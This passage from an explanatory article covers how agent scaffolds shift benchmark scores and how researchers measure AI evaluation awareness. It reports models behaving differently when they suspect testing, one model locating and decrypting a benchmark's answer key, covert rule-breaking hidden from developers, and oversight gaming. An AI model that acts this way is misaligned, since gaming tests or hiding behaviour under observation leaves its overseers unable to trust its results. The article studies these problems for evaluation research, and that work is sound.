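Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models differed by only 2.5 to 5 points with any one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues calculate that scaffolds produced 7.8 times as much variance as models, and they count six reversals out of a possible nine.

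The ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were tested. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, and their minimal scaffold had no retries, no error recovery and no way to shorten a long record. Testing three models of very different ability with three good scaffolds could have reversed the ratio.

Most of the scaffold effect also cancels when all the models use the same scaffold. Once each model's average and each scaffold's average are subtracted from the table, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 2 points. If a rerun changes 13% of results, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Two of the leads involved in the reversals were only half a point. The experiment is good evidence against comparing one model's score on a bare scaffold with another's on a full one, but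 weak evidence that the ranking of these three models depends on the scaffold.

### Which parts of a scaffold change the score

A scaffold's instructions may contradict those of the test. Agents taking AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. Under the instructions in a scaffold that HAL used, they were supposed to return an answer anyway and set a separate marker to "false". Some models then put an explanation in the answer field, which lowered their accuracy. Instructions can also leak answers, as when a scaffold supplied with a customer service benchmark included real test problems among its worked examples. Wording seems to matter less on simpler tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with one model on 198 science questions, and the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a significant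 difference.

*Tool format* explains part of Qwen's collapse with Goose. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen called nonexistent tools 69 times, nearly always one for reading files. OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose the model is meant to read text files by typing commands, as other models did. A change of tools may have little effect on other models. When Liu and Han removed either the editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks.

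Scaffolds also differ in how they handle a run whose record gets too long, a problem that also arose on ARC-AGI-3. mini-SWE-agent stops the run, which ended 11 of 45 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B, although most of those tasks also failed with the other scaffolds. Nanobot, another scaffold in Yao and colleagues' study, shortens the record, but in 38 of 237 runs it removed a tool's output before the model had seen it. In one of these runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of the same files and did not start writing its solution until its 46th request.

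*Retries* and *budgets* can interact. On the 445 other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds. One reason may be the limit on the length of a single response. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit it. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which was not quite significant (p = 0.076), so the limit probably explains some of the deficit but perhaps not all.

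A larger budget does not always help. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon barely changed. Reasoning can also help with one scaffold and not with another. When Liu and Han turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning, its score fell by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly with Claude Code and OpenCode.

The provider that serves the model can change the score in the same way, although it is not strictly part of the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name, without notice. A service that routes requests to several providers may also use copies of the model stored at different numerical precisions. Epoch AI found that one provider never received the setting for reasoning effort, so a model scored the same at low, medium and high. MiniMax,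 a Chinese AI developer, reports a 23-point difference on a customer service test between its own interface and the standard one.

### Ten runs or four scaffolds

The variance formula from the mouse experiments applies directly, with scaffolds in place of laboratories:

variance of the difference = 2 × (interaction variance ÷ scaffolds + run variance ÷ total runs)

Suppose that the interaction has a standard deviation of 4 points and that a model's score varies by 2 points from run to run. The variances are then 16 and 4. Ten runs of each model on one scaffold give

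√(2 × (16 ÷ 1 + 4 ÷ 10)) = √32.8 ≈ 5.7 points

and one run on each of four scaffolds gives

√(2 × (16 ÷ 4 + 4 ÷ 4)) = √10 ≈ 3.2 points

| Scaffolds | Runs on each | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Four runs on four scaffolds are much more informative than ten runs on one. A tester with one scaffold would also underestimate the error, as a laboratory working alone does. The tester would calculate it as √(2 × 4 ÷ 10), or 0.9 points, so a lead of 2 points would look significant.

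These figures leave out the error from the choice of tasks. Adding tasks reduces that error but not the interaction. Hardy and colleagues express this as a ceiling on *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models:

highest possible reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ scaffolds)

If the models' true averages also have a standard deviation of 4 points, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.8 with four, however many tasks the test has. In the HAL data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

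A spread of 4 points is plausible but may be high for models that work properly with every scaffold. In Yao and colleagues' results, the variation left over after subtracting the averages is about 2.0 points for nine of the models and 5.1 when Qwen3.8-27B is included. Both figures include some run-to-run variation because each combination ran only once. Spreading runs across scaffolds helps less if the interaction is 2 points instead of 4, but it still reduces the error from 3.0 points with ten runs on one scaffold to 2.0 with one run on each of four.

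### When the scaffolds are not a fair sample

The calculation assumes that the tester's scaffolds are a random sample of the ones that matter for the claim. In practice, testers use scaffolds that are popular or easy to install.

If the claim concerns only one scaffold, the assumption is unnecessary. A company that has settled on Claude Code wants to know which model works best with Claude Code, so the interaction is part of what it wants to measure. The ten runs on one scaffold are then the better design, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Hardy and colleagues found that the HAL benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold much more reliably (0.94 to 0.99) than they rank the models themselves (0.15 to 0.84).

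The assumption fails if the scaffolds are too similar. Four versions of the same simple loop are likely to help and hinder the same models. If the interactions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with four scaffolds is 4.7 points, not 3.2.

It also fails if the sample favours one of the models. Companies tune their scaffolds to their own models, so a sample of Claude Code and three scaffolds modelled on it could favour Claude, and adding more scaffolds of the same kind would not correct this. Some models are also trained on records from a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which such models lost up to 29 points when moved to another scaffold.

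Finally, one bad match between a model and a scaffold can shift the model's average over four scaffolds. Including Goose as one of the four lowers Qwen's average by about 10 points because of a missing file-reading tool. Whether to include that result depends on whether Qwen's users might run it with Goose.

### Three policies

A tester can give every model the same scaffold, give each model its best one, or test every model with several. Results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4-Preview show how much the choice can matter. The table gives the number of hard tasks each model passed out of 45, averaged over two runs.

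| Policy | DeepSeek | HY4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold: Claude Code | 23.5 | 23.5 | Tie |
| Common scaffold: mini-SWE-agent | 20.5 | 25.0 | HY4 |
| Common scaffold: OpenCode | 27.0 | 22.5 | DeepSeek |
| Each model's best scaffold | 27.0 | 25.0 | DeepSeek |
| Average of the three scaffolds | 23.7 | 23.7 | Tie |

*One common scaffold* shows which model does better under those particular conditions. It is cheap, other teams can repeat it, and nobody can win by putting more work into the scaffold. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models. However, a shared scaffold can still favor some models. A simple one suits models that can manage with a command line, and a tester who never tries another will not find out which models it holds back.

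Testing each model in *its best scaffold* measures what it can do when someone has made a serious effort to get the most out of it. This is the right measure for a company choosing between complete products, or for anyone who wants to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, since a low score from a poor scaffold would be falsely reassuring. Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the frontier.

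But the effort spent on each model's scaffold is rarely equal. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others. Picking the highest score also favors lucky runs. If a model is equally good with seven scaffolds and its score has a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the best of seven single runs will be about 2.7 points too high on average. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another avoids this bias. When Yao and colleagues did this, choosing a separate scaffold for each model changed the average score by less than 0.15 points compared with using one good scaffold for all, but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

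Testing with *several varied scaffolds* shows whether one model is better than another across the kinds of scaffold people use. This is the equivalent of heterogenization in mouse experiments, and the only one of the three policies that measures the interaction between model and scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models with at least two scaffolds that differ in some important way, such as how they handle long records or recover from errors. This policy costs more, and the average may not describe any system that people use. The tie between DeepSeek and HY4, for example, hides the most useful fact about them, which is that each does better with a different scaffold. Testers who follow this policy should therefore publish the result for every combination along with the average.

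Testing with several scaffolds is the best way to support a general claim about models, if the budget allows it. A tester who can afford only one scaffold should name it in the claim ("better with mini-SWE-agent") and, if possible, rerun the models with the closest scores on a second scaffold.

### What another team needs to reproduce a score

An evaluation report needs to describe the scaffold as well as name the model and the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold in seven parts: where the agent runs and within what limits, its tools, how the scaffold handles context, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks the agent's work, and what the agent may do without permission. The description of the tools needs to include their exact format and error messages as well as their names, since Qwen's trouble with Goose came from a detail of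 this kind.

The exact version matters because scaffolds change often. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular ones get more than two updates a day. Testers also need to publish any code they wrote to connect the scaffold to the benchmark, because readers can learn very little about the scaffold or the model from a score without knowing how complete that connection was. In one study that Liu and Han describe, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

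To reproduce a result, another team needs the model's dated version, reasoning effort and randomness settings, as well as the provider, the interface and the dates of the runs. It also needs the benchmark version, the task list, the network rules and the computer's memory limits. Even these details may not be enough if the provider later changes the model, so the original logs are worth keeping.

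The report should also give the number of runs and how they are combined into a score. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed on three in a row only about 42% of the time, so both teams have to define "passed" the same way. Publishing results for each task and run lets others make paired comparisons, and repeating the evaluation at least once with nothing changed shows how large a difference chance can produce.

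Evaluators should take the same care with excluded runs. In Starace's study, a software fault between Anthropic's service and the test program ended many of Opus 4.7's runs. On the harder questions, Opus scored 70% with the planner, actor and rater if those runs count as failures, and 84% if they are excluded. Starace reports both figures and identifies the fault, so another team can tell which figure its own score should match.

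## How models recognise a test, and how that is measured

A scaffold can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. For example, some test scaffolds provide a "submit" tool for handing in finished work, which ordinary users have little reason to provide. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it then behaves differently.

### Four things under one name

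Researchers use the term for at least four things, and a model can do one without the others.

The most specific way to recognise a test is *recognising a known benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, the model first suspected a test because the question was oddly specific. It then worked out which benchmark it was facing, and found and decrypted the answers. It recognised the benchmark on two questions, using 40.5 million tokens on one of them.

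A model can *judge that a situation looks artificial* even when its input doesn't come from a benchmark. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, gave the model Qwen3.5-27B messages from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. In 9.5% of cases, its reasoning included a remark that the user meant to evaluate it. Some of those users may really have been running a test, since people like to try tricks on chatbots.

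A model may also recognise a test without identifying its purpose. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) questioned GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work. Asked where a transcript came from, the model answered "a test" at least about 90% of the time. Asked whether the motive was to get a task done or to measure performance, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time. Even a model that identifies the purpose can misjudge what the tester wants. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that the test rewards obedience.

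Finally, a model may recognise a test without *saying so*. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from UK AISI for two versions of Claude:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anyone who counted only the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

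### What gives a test away

*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, looked for the features that make a situation seem unreal to a model. Its three authors and several models rated 198 prompts and transcripts for realism. Another model labelled each item for features such as typos or generic file names, and a regression estimated which features best predicted the models' realism ratings.

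In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typos suggested a real person. In agent tasks, simplified tools and placeholder names such as "foo/bar.py" and "/testbed/" suggested a test, while a user who changed the requirements halfway through seemed real. Requests that raised ethical questions looked like tests in both settings, probably because benchmarks of harmful requests contain many such questions.

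Implausible stakes are another clue. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's clearest remarks about testing came mainly in scenarios that were extreme or openly hinted at a test. In one extreme scenario, the model learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it. A folder that holds only what the task needs may also be a clue, because real project folders usually contain old drafts and unrelated files. Tasks taken from old public repositories have old dates and package versions, and can contain mismatches like the copy of jq that was too new to have the bug.

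The regression also picked up an artifact. A formal system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) made chats look like tests but agent tasks look real. The authors had generated their "real" agent transcripts with a coding tool called Aider, and they suspect that formality was simply a marker of those transcripts.

These clues all come from the apparatus, but unlike cue leakage, they carry information about the situation and none about the answer. In cue leakage, a mouse can learn from a valve's click which odour is coming. The folder name "/testbed/" is the same whichever solution is correct, so it can't help an agent fix a bug. The distinction is less sharp in a test of tendencies, because a model that recognises a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests can often guess which response the tester wants.

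### Asking the model to classify transcripts

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Researchers usually summarise the results with the *AUC* (area under the curve, also written AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, with ties counting as half. If two tests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two real conversations score 0.7 and 0.2, the test scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

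In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) built the first large benchmark of this kind, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Li and colleagues report that the best of nine leading models reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Devbunova (2026) reports in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that people did better overall, at about 0.92. However, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, cite a human score of 0.819 from the same work. They used only chat transcripts, which may explain the lower number.

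Li and colleagues updated the benchmark with 746 newer transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUCs of twelve models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. These AUCs are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because both the transcripts and the questions changed.

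The wording of the questions matters here, much as the choice of scaffold does elsewhere. Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues chose a set for each model from a pool of 20, and found that a fixed set could lower a model's AUC by up to 0.08. They also cite a comparison in which several *black-box* methods, which rely on questioning a model without looking inside it, gave conflicting results on the same transcripts.

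How realistic a real conversation seems to a model also depends on which model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding conversations, with each of the six as the assistant in some of them. All six judges found the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, and replacing the last few replies with new ones from the judging model did not remove the effect. A benchmark that took its real conversations mainly from Claude users would therefore make tests look easier to spot.

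Asking a model about tests can also suggest the idea to it. If the question raises every transcript's score equally, the AUC stays the same because the order does not change. But the question may affect ambiguous conversations more than obvious tests, and the AUC does not correct for that. A model could also answer dishonestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have tested. Donnelly and colleagues also point out that a correct answer to a later question does not show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working.

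### How often "test" is the right answer

A high AUC does not mean that a model is usually right when it says "test". That also depends on how common tests are.

Take a hypothetical model that flags 80% of tests and 10% of real use. Its AUC is 0.85, which is within the range that Li and colleagues found. If *p* is the share of cases that are tests, then

share of flags that are correct = 0.8*p* ÷ (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

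The table applies this to a million cases.

| Share that are tests | Tests flagged | Real use flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 400,000 | 50,000 | 89% |
| One in ten | 80,000 | 90,000 | 47% |
| One in a thousand | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% |

The model is equally good at telling tests from real use in all three rows. In the last row, almost every flag is wrong because real conversations far outnumber tests. For half of its flags to be correct there, the model could flag only about 0.08% of real conversations instead of 10%. Benchmarks of evaluation awareness contain roughly equal numbers of tests and real conversations, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy in daily use.

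A model can overcome a low base rate by combining clues. A clue that is eight times as common in tests as in real use multiplies the odds of a test by eight:

odds after the clue = odds before × 8

If the odds of a test start at 1 to 999, one such clue raises the probability to 0.8%, two to 6%, three to 34% and four to 80%. This assumes the clues are independent, and many are not. A benchmark that uses a "/testbed/" folder probably also has a "submit" tool, so the second clue adds less than the first.

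The base rate of tests also differs between situations. Real users often ask for help with a bug, but hardly anyone tells a model that a misaligned AI has stolen it. Most such messages may well come from tests, and if so, a single weak clue is enough for the model to conclude that it is being tested.

A comment on *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* offers a little evidence from real traffic. A reader reports trying two of the paper's questions on 100 prompts from Anthropic's internal coding traffic. With one question, Claude Sonnet 4 called 94 of the prompts real all three times, and the other six looked as if they might be tests. The other question produced many more false alarms. A hundred prompts are enough to detect a false-alarm rate of 10%, but not to distinguish 1% from 0.08%.

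### Counting remarks in the model's reasoning

The second method avoids the leading question. Another language model reads the reasoning that the tested model writes before answering and counts spontaneous remarks about being in a test.

Li and colleagues cite several counts of how often models remark on being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of some runs, while models that write no reasoning did so in under 1%. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

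The number of these remarks can change even when models recognise tests just as often. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic traced most of the increase to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently. The count can also fall because a model writes down less of its thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

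That card uses a somewhat different category, *verbalized metagaming*, for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it *oversight gaming*. Rates of metagaming are not comparable with rates of evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about its grader without doubting that the task is real.

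### Reading the distinction from internal activity

The third method uses the model's internal activity instead of its output. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *linear probe* uses a direction in those numbers to separate two kinds of text.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to build one. The researchers took pairs of texts that differed in whether they indicated a test. In one example, a question asks whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They averaged the activations for each kind of text, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to a length of one:

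direction = (average for tests − average for real use) ÷ length of that difference

To score a new text, the researchers multiplied its activations by the matching numbers in the direction and added up the products. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 5) for tests and (1, 5) for real use. The difference is (2, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new text with activations (2.5, 9) would score 2.5, which is closer to the average score of 3 for tests than to the average of 1 for real use. The second number has no effect because its average was the same in both groups. The researchers built 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, and kept the best probe for each training set.

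### Internal signals and model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) built probes for 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. They reported that the probes' signal grows with model size according to a power law, which would let researchers predict evaluation awareness in larger models. But they excluded the Qwen family, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected that those models had seen test data in training.

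Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applied the same method to more model sizes within each family, including Qwen. "Depth" is how far through the network the probe was when it worked best, and the last column shows how often the model was right when asked directly about the same 400 prompts.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUC | Depth | Correct when asked |
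|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| | 3 billion | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| | 7 billion | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| | 14 billion | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| | 32 billion | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| | 9 billion | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| | 27 billion | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
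| | 3 billion | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

No single power law fits these results. The signal weakens with model size in Gemma and rises and falls in Qwen. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, so some of Qwen's variation could be chance, but Gemma's decline is too large to be chance. The probe results also don't match the models' own answers. Llama's smallest model has the strongest internal signal in the table, but its answers were no better than guesses.

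Manek finds that the signal moves from late layers in small models to early layers in large ones. Large models may recognise the context sooner, or the probe may only be detecting particular words in the prompt. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which has 48 layers, a depth of 2% is the first layer. Manek reads the activations as they enter each layer, so at that point the network has not yet combined the words with one another. A probe there can detect which words a prompt contains, but not any conclusion the model has drawn from them.

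Size also matters little when researchers ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. Nayan and colleagues had 37 open models classify chat transcripts and found that a tenfold increase in size raised the AUC by only about 0.07. Training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. The best model reached an AUC of 0.714.

### What a probe may be detecting instead

If tests and real use differ in something besides purpose, such as format, a probe can separate them by that difference. Devbunova demonstrated this with prompts that varied purpose and format independently: exam questions, real requests, real requests that a language model had rewritten to look like exam questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test, which served as tests without a benchmark format. The table shows how many prompts two probes of the same Llama model flagged as tests.

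| Prompts | Usual training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe, trained on ordinary benchmarks and ordinary chats, learned to detect the format. It flagged nearly all the real requests that looked like exam questions and missed every test prompt that didn't. Rewriting real requests in a formal tone had almost no effect on it. The balanced probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, did much better, but it was tested on prompts from the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise the collections, particularly the dialogue test. Both probes also missed every prompt in two well-known test sets of harmful requests.

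Models that answer in words can make the same mistake. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama had both relied largely on format. When Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts, Gemma's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama's from 0.644 to 0.491.

Checking a probe properly requires knowing whether the model recognised a test in each prompt. Donnelly and colleagues tried to record this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5% of answers normally, in 94% when the instructions mentioned an evaluation, and in none when they ruled one out.

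Donnelly and colleagues then used three kinds of tool to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. These were linear probes, the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, and Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each had a median AUC of 0.66 for linear probes, 0.72 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.63 for Activation Oracles. These figures are biased upward because the researchers picked the best versions using the same results. On one of the four sets, all three tools were close to chance. On another, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97, so a tool could score highly there by detecting only that word.

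The section sign is an imperfect standard, however. It appeared in nearly all answers to exam questions but rarely in answers to harmful requests, where the original model had often said that the user might be testing it. A tool that correctly detected this suspicion would be scored lower as a result.

### The newest system cards

Developers publish their own measurements in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always spoken. The latest figures, for Claude Mythos 5.2, come from a procedure in which an investigator uses interpretability tools to examine each transcript of an automated behavioural audit. A second model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. In a post on LessWrong, cheema (2026),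 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more:

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The 43% reported for Mythos 5.2 is the share of tests in which the model both recognised the test and visibly acted on that recognition. A score of 6 requires evidence that the internal signal affected a concrete choice. Transcripts in which the signal was present but had no visible effect score between 2 and 5, and the published share excludes them. A model that recognised every test but never acted on it would therefore have a published share of 0%. The audit also provides no false-alarm rate, because it contains only tests.

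## Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The worry about evaluation awareness is that models can tell tests from real use and act on the difference, so that test results misrepresent how they behave outside tests. The detection studies support the claim that models can tell the difference, to a degree that varies by model and method, but they don't settle whether models act on it.

The argument can be written as a sum. Let *r* be the share of test runs that a model takes for tests, and *f* the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Suppose that it misbehaves at rate *T* when it thinks it is being tested and at rate *U* when it does not. If tests and real tasks are alike in every other way, then

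rate in tests = *rT* + (1 − *r*)*U*

rate in real use = *fT* + (1 − *f*)*U*

difference = (*r* − *f*) × (*T* − *U*)

Misbehaviour rates in tests and real use differ only if *r* differs from *f* and *T* differs from *U*. If the hypothetical model that flagged 80% of tests and 10% of real use misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise, it will misbehave in 3.6% of tests and 9.2% of real tasks. If it instead misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% otherwise, it will misbehave in 8.4% of tests and 2.8% of real tasks, so the test result will be three times the real rate. A tester who knows only that a model recognises tests can't tell whether the score overstates or understates misbehaviour in real use.

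### A man in the room

Pain researchers had long told one another that rodents seem to feel less pain while the handler stays in the room. In 2014 Robert Sorge, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues published a test of this. According to Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents*, they gave mice and rats a painful injection in the ankle, then either left at once or had somebody stay, and scored the animals' pain from their faces. The animals showed about 40% less pain when a man stayed than when a woman did. Science News' *You smell, and mice can tell* reports a 35% reduction, compared with either a woman's presence or a remote camera.

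A T-shirt that a man had worn the night before had the same effect, as did chemicals from the armpit and male guinea pigs, rats, cats and dogs. The smell raised the test animals' stress hormones, and stress dulls pain. Mogil's group went back to its old records and found that mice tested by men had been less sensitive to pain at baseline than mice tested by women.

The effect weakened after 30 to 60 minutes, so Mogil suggests that a male experimenter sit with the animals for a while before starting, according to McGill University, where the group worked. This may not always be enough. In *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats*, the influence of a male experimenter did not fade over 14 days, despite regular handling, and worn T-shirts had inconsistent effects. Both findings can hold because an animal can calm down within an hour and still be just as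 stressed the next day.

A mouse can react this way without any concept of being tested. It is reacting to a smell, and a tomcat's smell has the same effect as a scientist's. Similarly, when a model behaves differently in a test, something in the context is affecting it. The cause may be a belief about being tested, but it may also be the format of the prompt or an odd name in it.

### Why a correlation is not enough

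Models that remark on being tested often behave better. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such remarks with more refusals and inflated safety scores. But a blatantly harmful request can lead a model both to suspect a test and to refuse, without either causing the other.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave three open models thousands of harmful requests. One model, QwQ-32B, carried out 16.4% of the tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test and 38.8% when it did not. Abdelnabi and Salem think the tasks in the second group were less harmful. They then edited the model so that the share of answers in which its reasoning mentioned a test rose from 17.7% to 57.9%. If these mentions, or the belief behind them, had caused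 the 22-point gap, the edit should have lowered compliance by about 9 points. They saw no significant change, although the language model that scored the answers may have missed partial refusals.

### Editing the model's written reasoning

A stronger method is to change the model's suspicion that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in a joint study of covert actions, meaning rule-breaking that a model hides from its users or developers. According to Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning and let it continue, and covert actions became more common. When they inserted test-aware passages from the model's other runs into reasoning that had none, covert actions became less common. Hobbhahn calls the change statistically clear but far from total, perhaps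 because the model weighs several considerations at once, or because removing the remarks does not remove whatever led the model to make them.

However, Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of edit changed the answers of open reasoning models only slightly, if at all.

Experiments that remove remarks about testing from a model's reasoning can understate how much recognising a test affects its behaviour. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. The model still added type hints more often in tests, by 7.0%, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3%. Because these models were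 deliberately trained to behave this way, the results show that a behaviour can persist without the remarks, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

The edits can also overstate the effect. A passage about whether the model is being tested usually goes on to discuss rules and consequences, so inserting it may work as a reminder to be careful. A fair control would be an equally cautious passage that doesn't mention a test.

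The kind of test the model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two suspicions in Qwen3-32B: that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, and that the user is testing its boundaries. Compliance with requests from a safety benchmark was 24 to 46 points higher with the first suspicion than with the second. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a remark expressing one suspicion or the other, and 10 of 11 such openings moved compliance in the predicted direction. If the openings had no effect, ten or more would do so by chance about 0.6% of the time. A count of remarks that combines the two suspicions could therefore stay the same while behaviour changed a great deal.

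### Editing the internal signal

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, without changing the test's text. They call this *steering*. According to Hobbhahn, when Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn would expect this if the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, but adds that questions about causation remain.

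Abdelnabi and Salem steered their three models by shifting the 800 rows of weights that lined up best with the signal. They then gave the models 150 pairs of requests for forged documents, such as a university transcript. In each pair, one request named a real institution and the other named an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model used the tool that produces the document.

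| Model | Name in the request | Unedited | Signal weakened | Signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

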